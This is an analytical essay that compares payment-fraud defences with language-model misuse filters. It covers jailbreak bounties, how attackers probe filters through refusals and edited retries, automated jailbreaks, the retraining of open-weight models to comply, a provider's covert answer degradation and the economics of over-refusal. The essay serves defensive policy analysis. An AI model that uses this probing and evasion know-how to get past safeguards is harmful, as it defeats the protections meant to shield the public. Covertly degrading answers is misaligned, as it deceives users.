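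The range also leaves out differences between the tests. Anthropic changed the questions and the payments after the first two tests, and skilled red-teamers may have spent more time on one system than another. Queries are not really independent either, since someone close to a working attack sends many similar ones.

A bounty also misses attacks that its participants can't find. When participants attacked the cascade of two classifiers, none found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A rate per million queries is therefore a poor guide to the danger from a skilled group, which needs only one universal jailbreak and can use it repeatedly.

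### Where random approval could be defended

Approving some flagged payments at random works because the loss is limited, the company can choose to bear it, and a chargeback later shows which payments were fraudulent. A weapons filter meets none of these conditions. Suppose it blocks 10,000 requests and 1 percent of them are harmful. Approving 5 percent at random would release about five harmful answers. If the expected damage averaged $1 million per answer, the experiment would cost $5 million, and strangers would bear most of it. The provider would also learn almost nothing, because users who succeeded in causing harm would not report it.

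An attacker could also exploit the policy. If each request that would otherwise be blocked has a 5 percent chance of approval, someone who sends 59 of them has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A card thief can do the same, but may need a new stolen card for each attempt.

A provider can have a reviewer read the answer the model would have given, without showing it to the user. For dangerous subjects, even this needs tight security, since it creates the text the filter is meant to prevent. Reviewing a sample of blocked requests without generating answers would be safer and would still reveal many false positives.

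Random approval is easier to justify when a mistake does little damage and someone will report it. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that sends marketing emails, and a filter blocks those that look like spam. The company could send 5 percent of the blocked emails and count how many recipients mark them as spam. Each recipient loses a few seconds, and their reports supply the missing labels. The company should make the random choice once for each account, so a spammer can't get through by trying again.

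The same approach might work for a filter that sends harmless programming requests to a weaker model because they contain words like "hook". But it would be indefensible for requests about pathogens, attacks on power grids or the sexual abuse of children, even if the labels were very useful.

### Who pays for card fraud

Cardholders report fraud partly because the law protects them when they do. In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, according to CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. If the thief used only the card number online or by phone, the cardholder owes nothing. An issuer must carry out a reasonable investigation before charging the customer.

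American debit cards offer weaker protection. America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* explains that a debit customer's liability can become unlimited if the customer takes too long to report fraud that appears on a statement. But a bank can't increase the customer's liability for carelessness such as writing the PIN on the card, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. In the European Union, the bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, as Berryman (2026) notes in *The fraud report is a third ledger*.

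The issuer or the shop bears the remaining loss. For an online purchase without 3-D Secure, the shop usually pays. If the issuer confirmed the customer's identity through 3-D Secure, Visa's rules prevent the issuer from raising a fraud dispute, so it bears the loss. This gives the shop a reason to use 3-D Secure and the issuer a reason to check identity well.

How card fraud losses are divided has changed over time. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* reports who bore these losses on debit cards from large American issuers.

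| | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shops | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | less than 1.8% | 21.8% |

The cardholders' share is surprisingly large, given that the law limits what they owe. In a briefing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Hayashi (2026) finds that cardholders' losses rose in shops and online, but does not determine why. Merchants' losses on online purchases more than doubled in two years, from 5.4 to 12.8 cents per $100, on networks that combine authorization and clearing in one message. These networks handle only about 5 percent of online debit spending.

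Visa also penalizes shops that have too many problems, whoever paid for them. Each month it calculates

(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled online and other card-not-present payments

Visa's limit for a shop in the United States, Canada, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region fell from 2.2 percent in 2025 to 1.5 percent on April 1, 2026. It applies only to shops with at least 1,500 reports and disputes in a month. Visa classes an acquirer as above standard at 0.5 percent across all its shops and as excessive at 0.7 percent. This gives an acquirer a reason to watch or drop its riskiest shops.

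Suppose a shop has 100,000 online payments in a month, 900 fraud reports and 700 disputes. The reports and disputes together equal 1.6 percent of payments, a ratio that Visa treated as acceptable in March 2026 but excessive in April. A shop that exceeds the limit more than once in 12 months may have to pay $8 for each subsequent report or dispute, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com. Another month like this one could cost the shop $12,800.

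Berryman points out that 3-D Secure can move the loss to the issuer, but the fraud stays in this count because the issuer must still report it. A shop therefore has a reason to prevent fraud even when someone else pays the refund.

### Who pays for misuse

All the parties to a card payment have agreed to the network's rules, directly or through a bank, so the network can make one of them pay for the loss. Most victims of language model misuse have no agreement with the provider. A pensioner who loses $5,000 to a fake bank letter can't charge the loss back to the company whose model wrote it.

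A provider that does not pay for this harm has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the provider $1 in lost goodwill, and a harmful answer costs other people $1,000 on average. If the provider expects lawsuits and bad publicity to cost it only 1 percent of that amount, it expects to lose $10 from a miss. Under the earlier threshold rule, it would block a request when the probability of harm reached 9 percent. If it had to pay the whole $1,000, it would block at 0.1 percent.

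Providers have other reasons to be careful, including their own principles, worried business customers and the prospect of regulation. Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology questions on Fable 5 would be hard to explain by expected lawsuits alone. But when a provider misses misuse it could have stopped, nothing automatically makes it bear the resulting losses.

A chargeback system for misuse would also need a way to establish what caused the loss. A card dispute concerns one identifiable payment of a known amount. If a criminal used a chatbot in a fraud that took three months, a court might have to decide how much the chatbot contributed, what the criminal would have done without it, and whether the provider could reasonably have noticed the misuse.

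### New laws and lawsuits

Recent American laws require large AI companies to disclose more about serious risks, but they don't entitle each victim to a refund. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to be transparent and report incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

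SB 53 also sets up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Plural Policy. This is the law's closest equivalent to a cardholder's dispute form, but people can use it only if they know an AI model was involved. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, and it keeps details of weaknesses from attackers. But it also prevents other developers from using the reports to improve their filters, whereas issuers' fraud reports reach the card network.

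Before the bill passed, lawmakers narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In those categories, a company that discovers a dangerous failure before anyone is hurt may not have to report it. Fraud teams learn from stopped attempts as well as completed thefts, so the narrower definition probably leaves out useful information.

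Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Faster reporting helps only after a company has discovered the incident, and silent misuse is harder to discover than to report.

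Laws could help uncover missed misuse by requiring independent audits. An auditor who could inspect a provider's review samples and red-team results might find weaknesses that no user would report. The benefit would depend on what auditors could see and test.

Lawsuits come closer to making a provider pay. Several users and families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was an unsafe product that encouraged delusions or suicide. OpenAI has announced added protections for young users.

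These claims concern harm to the chatbot's own users, and those users or their families can find the conversations. A stranger harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot has much less evidence. A lawsuit can cost the chatbot's provider money and also supply labels for training, since it can reveal conversations that a filter missed. But it may come years after the chatbot's answer, and a handful of extreme cases is a poor sample for training a filter.

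### Liability can also cause too much blocking

In *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, the Merchants Payments Coalition objects that American shops bear half of debit fraud losses even though they already pay for expected fraud through card fees. The coalition lobbies for shops, but the Federal Reserve's figures support its claim about shops' share of the losses.

The company that declines an honest buyer often isn't the one that loses the sale. Under the American fee limits, a large issuer earns about 22 to 24 cents on a debit payment, and the average online debit purchase is about $64. If the issuer would bear the loss from fraud, it should decline a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.22 / (0.22 + 64), or about 0.3 percent. But if the shop's margin is 30 percent, a wrongful decline also costs the shop $19. If the issuer had to bear that loss too, its threshold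 would rise to about 23 percent.

The issuer has some reason to avoid declining honest buyers, since a customer whose card is repeatedly declined may switch to another issuer's card. But while chargebacks measure the cost of missed fraud and determine who pays it, no rule makes the issuer pay for a sale the shop loses to a false decline, so that loss mostly stays with the shop.

A law that made AI providers pay for every harmful answer would create the same imbalance. In the earlier example, a provider that bore the full $1,000 of harm but only $1 of the cost of a wrongful refusal would block any request with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of harm. If a wrongful refusal costs $50 in total, mostly in the user's lost work, the threshold that counts everyone's losses is 50 / 1,050, or about 5 percent, so the fully liable provider would block far too much. The provider with almost no liability,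 whose threshold is 9 percent, would block too little.

Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether the provider took reasonable care, instead of making it pay for every miss. A provider could then defend a decision to answer a question that helps thousands of honest users, even if someone later misused the answer. Auditors could also report wrongful refusals alongside misses, so that a provider couldn't improve its safety record just by refusing more people.

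## How attackers adapt and defenders respond

A filter's measured catch rate reflects how attackers behaved during the test. Afterwards they can probe the filter to learn what gets through, switch to a method it doesn't recognize, or move to a target with weaker protection. Fraud teams have long dealt with all three, and banks have unusually detailed records of what thieves did after chip cards were introduced.

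### Card testing

Someone who buys 10,000 stolen card numbers doesn't know which cards still work, because some have expired and cardholders have cancelled others. To find out, thieves use card testing, in which a program tries a very small payment on each card, or saves the card to an account at an online shop, and records which attempts succeed. Thieves prefer saving cards because this usually leaves nothing on the cardholder's statement, according to Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*. They then use or sell the cards that work.

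Other thieves guess card details instead of buying them. A three-digit security code has 1,000 possible values, so a thief with unlimited attempts would need about 500 on average. If the issuer blocks the card after ten wrong codes, the thief has a 1 percent chance of guessing the right one. The issuer can enforce this limit because it receives every attempt on its card, whichever shop the thief uses. A shop may receive only one or two attempts on each of thousands of cards, so it has to limit attempts by internet address or customer account instead.

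Card testing attempts on Stripe rose more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2022. At the peak of a wave that lasted from February to August 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. A card testing attack can bankrupt a small shop within hours, because the shop pays a network fee on every attempt. Declined attempts also damage the shop's reputation with issuers, which may then decline more payments from its honest customers even after the attack ends.

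Stripe added dozens of rate limiters, which cap how many requests its system processes in a short time, and these alone blocked nearly 40 million test payments that year. It also built a model to recognize individual test payments. Card networks provide no labels for card testing, so Stripe had to develop its own to train the model. Stripe says these and other changes halved the number of successful attacks and did not block more legitimate payments.

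Thieves also hide their tests among the payments of large businesses. 50,000 test payments are obvious at a shop that normally takes 1,000 payments a day. At a business with a million payments a day, they raise the total by only 5 percent, as a marketing campaign might. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* reports that Stripe uses machine learning to tell the two apart.

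In May 2025 Stripe announced a foundation model for payments, a large general-purpose model trained on tens of billions of transactions. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, the share of card testing attacks on large businesses that Stripe detected rose from 59 to 97 percent, so misses fell from 41 in every 100 attacks to three. Stripe (2025) describes the same improvement as a 64 percent increase (97 / 59 = 1.64) that happened "practically overnight". Neither source gives the new model's false positive rate, and the 97 percent can include only attacks that Stripe eventually recognized.

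### What a decline reveals

Card testing works because the issuer's answer is useful to the thief. An approval shows that the card works, and a precise reason for a decline can show which detail to correct. A vague reason reveals less to the thief but also gives honest shops less information.

Many issuers used to send the same code for every decline. Visa's *New Rules and Fees to Enhance Ecosystem Risk Performance* (2019) explains that shops could not tell an empty account from a blocked card, so they kept retrying payments that could not succeed. These retries raised costs and interfered with fraud detection. Visa therefore grouped the codes by whether the issuer will never approve the payment, cannot approve it now, or cannot approve it with these details. From April 2020, it expected issuers to use generic codes for no more than 5 percent of their declines.

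A shop can receive a precise reason for a decline without showing it to the buyer. According to American Banker, Visa's subsidiary Verifi sells tools that help shops adjust decline messages to combat card testing. Stripe shows shops which features contributed to a decline, such as the number of cards previously used from the same internet address.

The person reading a chatbot's refusal may be an attacker, who learns from it that the wording failed. If the refusal names a category, the attacker also learns which filter acted. But an honest user needs the same information to understand why the chatbot refused a chemistry question and how to rephrase it.

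Visa treats some edited retries as abuse. After a decline, some shops and acquirers changed details such as the shop's country or type of business, looking for a gap in the issuer's controls. Visa's rules now forbid them to change anything except the amount, and Visa charges for violations. Edited prompts are harder to judge because a question can have several honest wordings, while a shop has only one true country. A language model provider therefore can't treat one edited prompt as evidence of an attack, though hundreds of edits to the same prompt are more suspicious.

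### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Users learn least about a safeguard when they don't know it has acted. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026. When users asked for certain help with building leading language models, Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's answers less useful without telling them. It did notify users when the model's biology and cybersecurity fallbacks acted.

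Anthropic disclosed the capability limits on Claude Fable 5 in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which reports its safety tests. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company estimated the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

Criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, objected that the limits could hurt people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's.

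By the next day, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could launch sooner with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

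An attacker who gets no signal from a filter can't easily tell whether a new wording worked. If the filter is visible, it has to withstand repeated attempts by someone who knows the result of each one. Flagging a wider range of wordings can make a visible filter more robust, but it also catches more honest requests.

But the secrecy probably would not have lasted. People who build language models run the code they receive and measure the results, so many would eventually have noticed consistently poor answers. A company that sent a million typical requests would have received about 300 weakened answers without knowing which ones, so it would have had reason to doubt all its results on the subject.

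Users can't report a refusal they don't know about, so hidden limits also deprive a provider of complaints that help it find false positives. Outsiders would have had no good way to check Anthropic's claim that false positives were rare.

Card issuers keep how their fraud models work secret too, but a customer always knows whether a payment went through. A language model provider can likewise hide how its filter scores a request but tell users when it has acted.

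### Charging for failed attempts

Defenders can also make probing cost money. Visa charges a shop for every retry after the issuer has said it will never approve the payment. If the problem may be temporary, such as a low balance, the shop can retry 20 times in 30 days for free. *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026), a notice from the payment company Checkout.com, says the fee on payments between certain regions would rise from 15 to 25 cents in April 2026. PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* lists a fee of 10 cents for domestic payments.

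Declines for wrong card details have a separate allowance, because honest customers mistype numbers. The fee applies only after a shop has more than 25,000 such declines in 30 days. If a card tester caused 45,000 and the fee was 25 cents per decline, the shop would owe about $5,000 for the last 20,000.

Mastercard has similar fees. The Canadian bank TD bills shops 74 cents when the same Mastercard has ten failed attempts within 24 hours. TD's *Excessive Transaction Attempts, PCN Compliance Integrity Fees and Advice Decline Fees* (2026) says such attempts usually come from fraudsters testing cards. Because the shop pays the fee, it does little to deter the thief directly, but it gives the shop a reason to limit attempts.

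Anthropic charges the account that sent the request, even for some requests that its filters stop before any answer appears. These include some biology requests and requests stopped as distillation or as restricted work on leading language models. Cybersecurity requests stopped at that point are free. If a filter stops an answer partway, the user pays for the prompt and the text already generated.

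These charges deter large campaigns much more than small ones. If a provider charges $5 per million input tokens, a refused request of 1,000 tokens costs half a cent. Someone who tries 300 variations of a request pays $1.50, which will not stop anyone who wants to build a weapon. A distillation campaign of 16 million refused requests costs $80,000. An attacker with a stolen API key pays nothing, because the bill goes to the key's owner.

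A free allowance like Visa's would be fairer to honest users. For example, a provider could charge only after an account's tenth refused request in a month. Most people the filter wrongly refused would pay nothing, while someone sending thousands of variations of a request would pay for nearly all of them.

The pattern of refusals is probably more useful to the provider than the money. Automated probing can defeat strong filters, but it triggers many flags, which is a reason to monitor accounts as well as individual requests.

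### When an accurate model becomes outdated

If thieves find a method that works, they use it more, and a model trained on earlier fraud becomes less accurate. Statisticians call this concept drift. Mao and colleagues focus on drift in which a payment with the same features becomes more or less likely to be fraudulent:

Pₜ₊₁(fraud | features) ≠ Pₜ(fraud | features)

Suppose new customers normally place 100 orders a week for a gift card, and two of them are fraudulent. The shop's model learns to give these orders a 2 percent probability of fraud. Thieves then notice that the shop approves such orders and place 60 a week, while honest customers still place 98. The true probability is now 60 / 158, or 38 percent. That is above the 26 percent threshold in the first shop example, but the old model still gives 2 percent, so the shop keeps approving them.

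Fraud teams can retrain when they detect such a change, or retrain constantly. Detecting rapid changes takes a lot of computation, while constant retraining can update the model only as fast as new labels arrive. The short-term fraud rates that Mao and colleagues calculate for each product help with both problems, because the model can respond to a rising rate without retraining.

Honest customers change their behaviour too. An advertising campaign can cause a sudden rush of orders for one product. Similarly, news of a disease outbreak might prompt thousands of people to ask a language model how a virus spreads. A filter that treats every unusual increase as an attack would block these people when they most want an answer.

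Fraudsters also invent new kinds of abuse. Stripe's engineers describe a shift from mainly stolen-card purchases to a growing mix that includes card testing. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* also describes people who sign up for thousands of free trials, or who run up charges on a usage-based plan without intending to pay. Each kind of abuse needs its own predictions, because a model that recognizes stolen cards may miss someone who abuses free trials with their own card.

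### How long a repair takes

During the 2022 wave, Stripe's engineers streamlined the flow of data into its fraud system so that they could launch an upgraded model within an hour instead of a day or two. Stripe also updates its risk systems daily with estimates of how common card testing is.

Anthropic needed several weeks to revise Fable 5's biology filter. The comparison with Stripe is imperfect because Stripe was updating models for a kind of fraud it had already defined, while Anthropic was changing which questions the filter should block. Anthropic also says making a filter resist jailbreaks requires further research and testing.

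Fixing one new jailbreak can be much faster. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defender could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They used a language model to generate many variations of each example, then retrained a classifier that screens requests on these variations.

Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best method tested cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15. If half of all attempts had succeeded before, about 0.2 percent of the similar attacks and 3 percent of the less similar ones would succeed afterwards.

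These results depend on having an example of the jailbreak, which can be hard to get because successful attackers don't report what they did. If a provider takes three weeks to discover a jailbreak, cutting the retraining time from a day to an hour barely shortens the total response time. The provider also has to check that the new filter doesn't block more legitimate requests or miss attacks that the old one caught.

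### Stolen cards and copied jailbreaks

A thief can use a stolen card only until the issuer cancels it, and only up to the credit limit. A jailbreak works until the provider repairs the filter, but there is no similar limit on how much it can be used. If one person posts it online, thousands can use it at the same time.

Delay can therefore be far more expensive for a provider. Suppose one person uses a jailbreak on the first day and the number of users doubles every day. Over n days, the total number of uses is

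1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

Suppose people use a method of evading the filter once on the first day, and the number of daily uses then doubles each day. They will have used it 1,023 times after ten days, but only 31 times after five, so a provider that repairs the filter in five days instead of ten prevents 97 percent of the uses. When a thief uses a stolen card at a steady rate, halving the time before cancellation prevents only about half of the purchases.

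Real jailbreaks often spread more slowly. Someone planning serious harm has a reason to keep a jailbreak secret, because the provider may find a public one and fix the filter. A jailbreak may also fail on another model or for a user who doesn't know how to adapt it.

The equivalent of a jailbreak in payments is a loophole in the fraud system. If a shop fails to limit attempts on its payment page, any number of thieves can test cards there. Closing the loophole stops all of them, just as repairing a filter stops everyone who relies on the same jailbreak. A stolen card is closest to a single user account, which the provider can suspend without repairing the filter. A provider needs both responses, because other users can still use the jailbreak after one account is suspended, and an attacker who keeps an account can look for a new jailbreak once the filter is repaired.

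Fraud teams can also reverse some fraudulent payments after they go through. For several hours after a payment, Stripe keeps collecting evidence from other transactions. If the thief tries the card again elsewhere, Stripe may reverse the first charge before the cardholder disputes it. Each new attempt therefore puts the thief's earlier charges at risk of reversal. A chatbot provider can close a flagged user's account, but it can't take back the answers the user has already received.

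### Where fraud went after chip cards

Attackers sometimes give up on a strong defence and look for a weaker one. The best evidence comes from the introduction of chip cards. A chip generates a new code for each payment, so data copied from one purchase can't be used to imitate the chip. But the chip doesn't protect online purchases, where the buyer only types in the card details.

*The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) compares several countries. Britain had adopted chip cards by 2010. In October 2015, card networks in the United States began holding shops without chip terminals responsible for certain counterfeit losses. The American figures below come from the Federal Reserve (2018).

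| Type of fraud | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Britain, counterfeit cards, 2010 and 2017 | £47.6 million | £24.2 million | −49% |
| Britain, lost or stolen cards, 2010 and 2017 | £44.2 million | £92.5 million | +109% |
| Britain, all card fraud, 2010 and 2017 | £365.2 million | £566.0 million | +55% |
| United States, in person, 2015 and 2016 | $3.7 billion | $2.9 billion | −22% |
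| United States, online and other remote payments, 2015 and 2016 | $3.4 billion | $4.6 billion | +35% |

By 2017, remote purchases accounted for 72 percent of British card fraud, which suggests displacement. But people were also spending much more by card, so although total fraud rose by more than half, it fell slightly as a share of spending, from 7.4 to 7.0 pence per £100.

Online spending grew in the United States as well. If remote fraud had stayed at its 2015 rate of 15.5 cents per $100, the growth in spending would have added about $0.4 billion in fraud. The rise in the rate to 18.7 cents added the other $0.8 billion. That roughly matches the $0.8 billion fall in fraud at shops, but it doesn't prove that the same thieves moved online.

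In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) found no such surge on ordinary debit cards. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the remote fraud rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, before chip cards were common. Over the next two years it rose by less than 2 cents. Hayashi suggests that American shops and banks already had fairly good online defences, and that thieves could still commit fraud in shops, so they had less reason to move online.

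One reason is that many shop terminals still accept the old magnetic stripe when they can't read the chip. The Kansas City Fed reports that counterfeit fraud on these debit networks was 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 and 9.1 cents in 2021. Hayashi reports that it had fallen only to 8.0 cents by 2023.

Australia had a similar gap, because networks began to shift counterfeit losses to shops without chip terminals in 2013 but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to accept chips. Counterfeit fraud rose after the 2013 change because thieves could still use fake cards at cash machines. Such fraud fell in 2017 to its lowest level since the country began adopting chip cards.

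Defenders can later add protection where the fraud has moved. *Remote Card Payment Fraud* (Hayashi, 2020) reports that Australia, France and Britain all reduced their remote fraud rates through coordinated efforts. In France, 73 percent of merchants supported 3-D Secure by 2017. But thieves keep adapting. Which?, a British consumer organization, says one-time passcodes and app checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly. Cases of remote card fraud in Britain rose by 13 percent in 2025 to a record 3.2 million.

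### Moving to open-weight models

If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the user can try an open-weight model. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. The chatbot provider's filters and account records don't apply there, because the user controls the whole system. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can retrain it to comply.

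The card industry could push businesses to fix the weaknesses that thieves used. Card networks made shops without chip terminals pay for counterfeit fraud, and Australia's payment industry set a deadline for upgrading cash machines. Nobody can force such an upgrade on people who have downloaded a published model. Its developer can release a safer version, but users can keep their copies of the old one.

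The value of filtering a hosted model therefore depends on how many attackers switch and how much help they get elsewhere:

share of harm prevented = 1 − (share who switch × share of the help the other model gives)

Suppose 80 percent of the attackers a filter stops switch to an open-weight model that is half as useful to them as the hosted one. The filter still prevents 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent, of the harm they would have done. If a new open-weight model is as useful to them as the hosted one, the share prevented falls to 20 percent.

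The delay before this happens also has value. If an equally useful open-weight model appears after nine months, a filter that prevents $10 million of harm a month will have prevented $90 million. Defenders can also use those nine months to prepare. For example, software companies can fix security flaws that the new model can find, so that attackers have fewer to exploit when they later get similar help from an open-weight model.

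Misuse that a hosted model's filters miss does less added harm if an open-weight model would have been equally useful to the attacker. A provider should therefore review its filters whenever a strong open-weight model appears, as well as when it launches its own new model. It may be able to relax the filters on tasks that other models can do equally well, and concentrate on help that only its own models can give.

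A provider shouldn't assume that every user it blocks will switch to an open-weight model. American debit fraud did not surge online when chip cards arrived, and running a large model takes money and technical skill. A person who wants a convincing letter to defraud a pensioner may give up after a refusal, or write a worse letter without help. A well-funded group planning an attack can probably hire someone to run an open-weight model. Against such a group, the filter's value depends mostly on how far the best open-weight model lags behind the filtered model.
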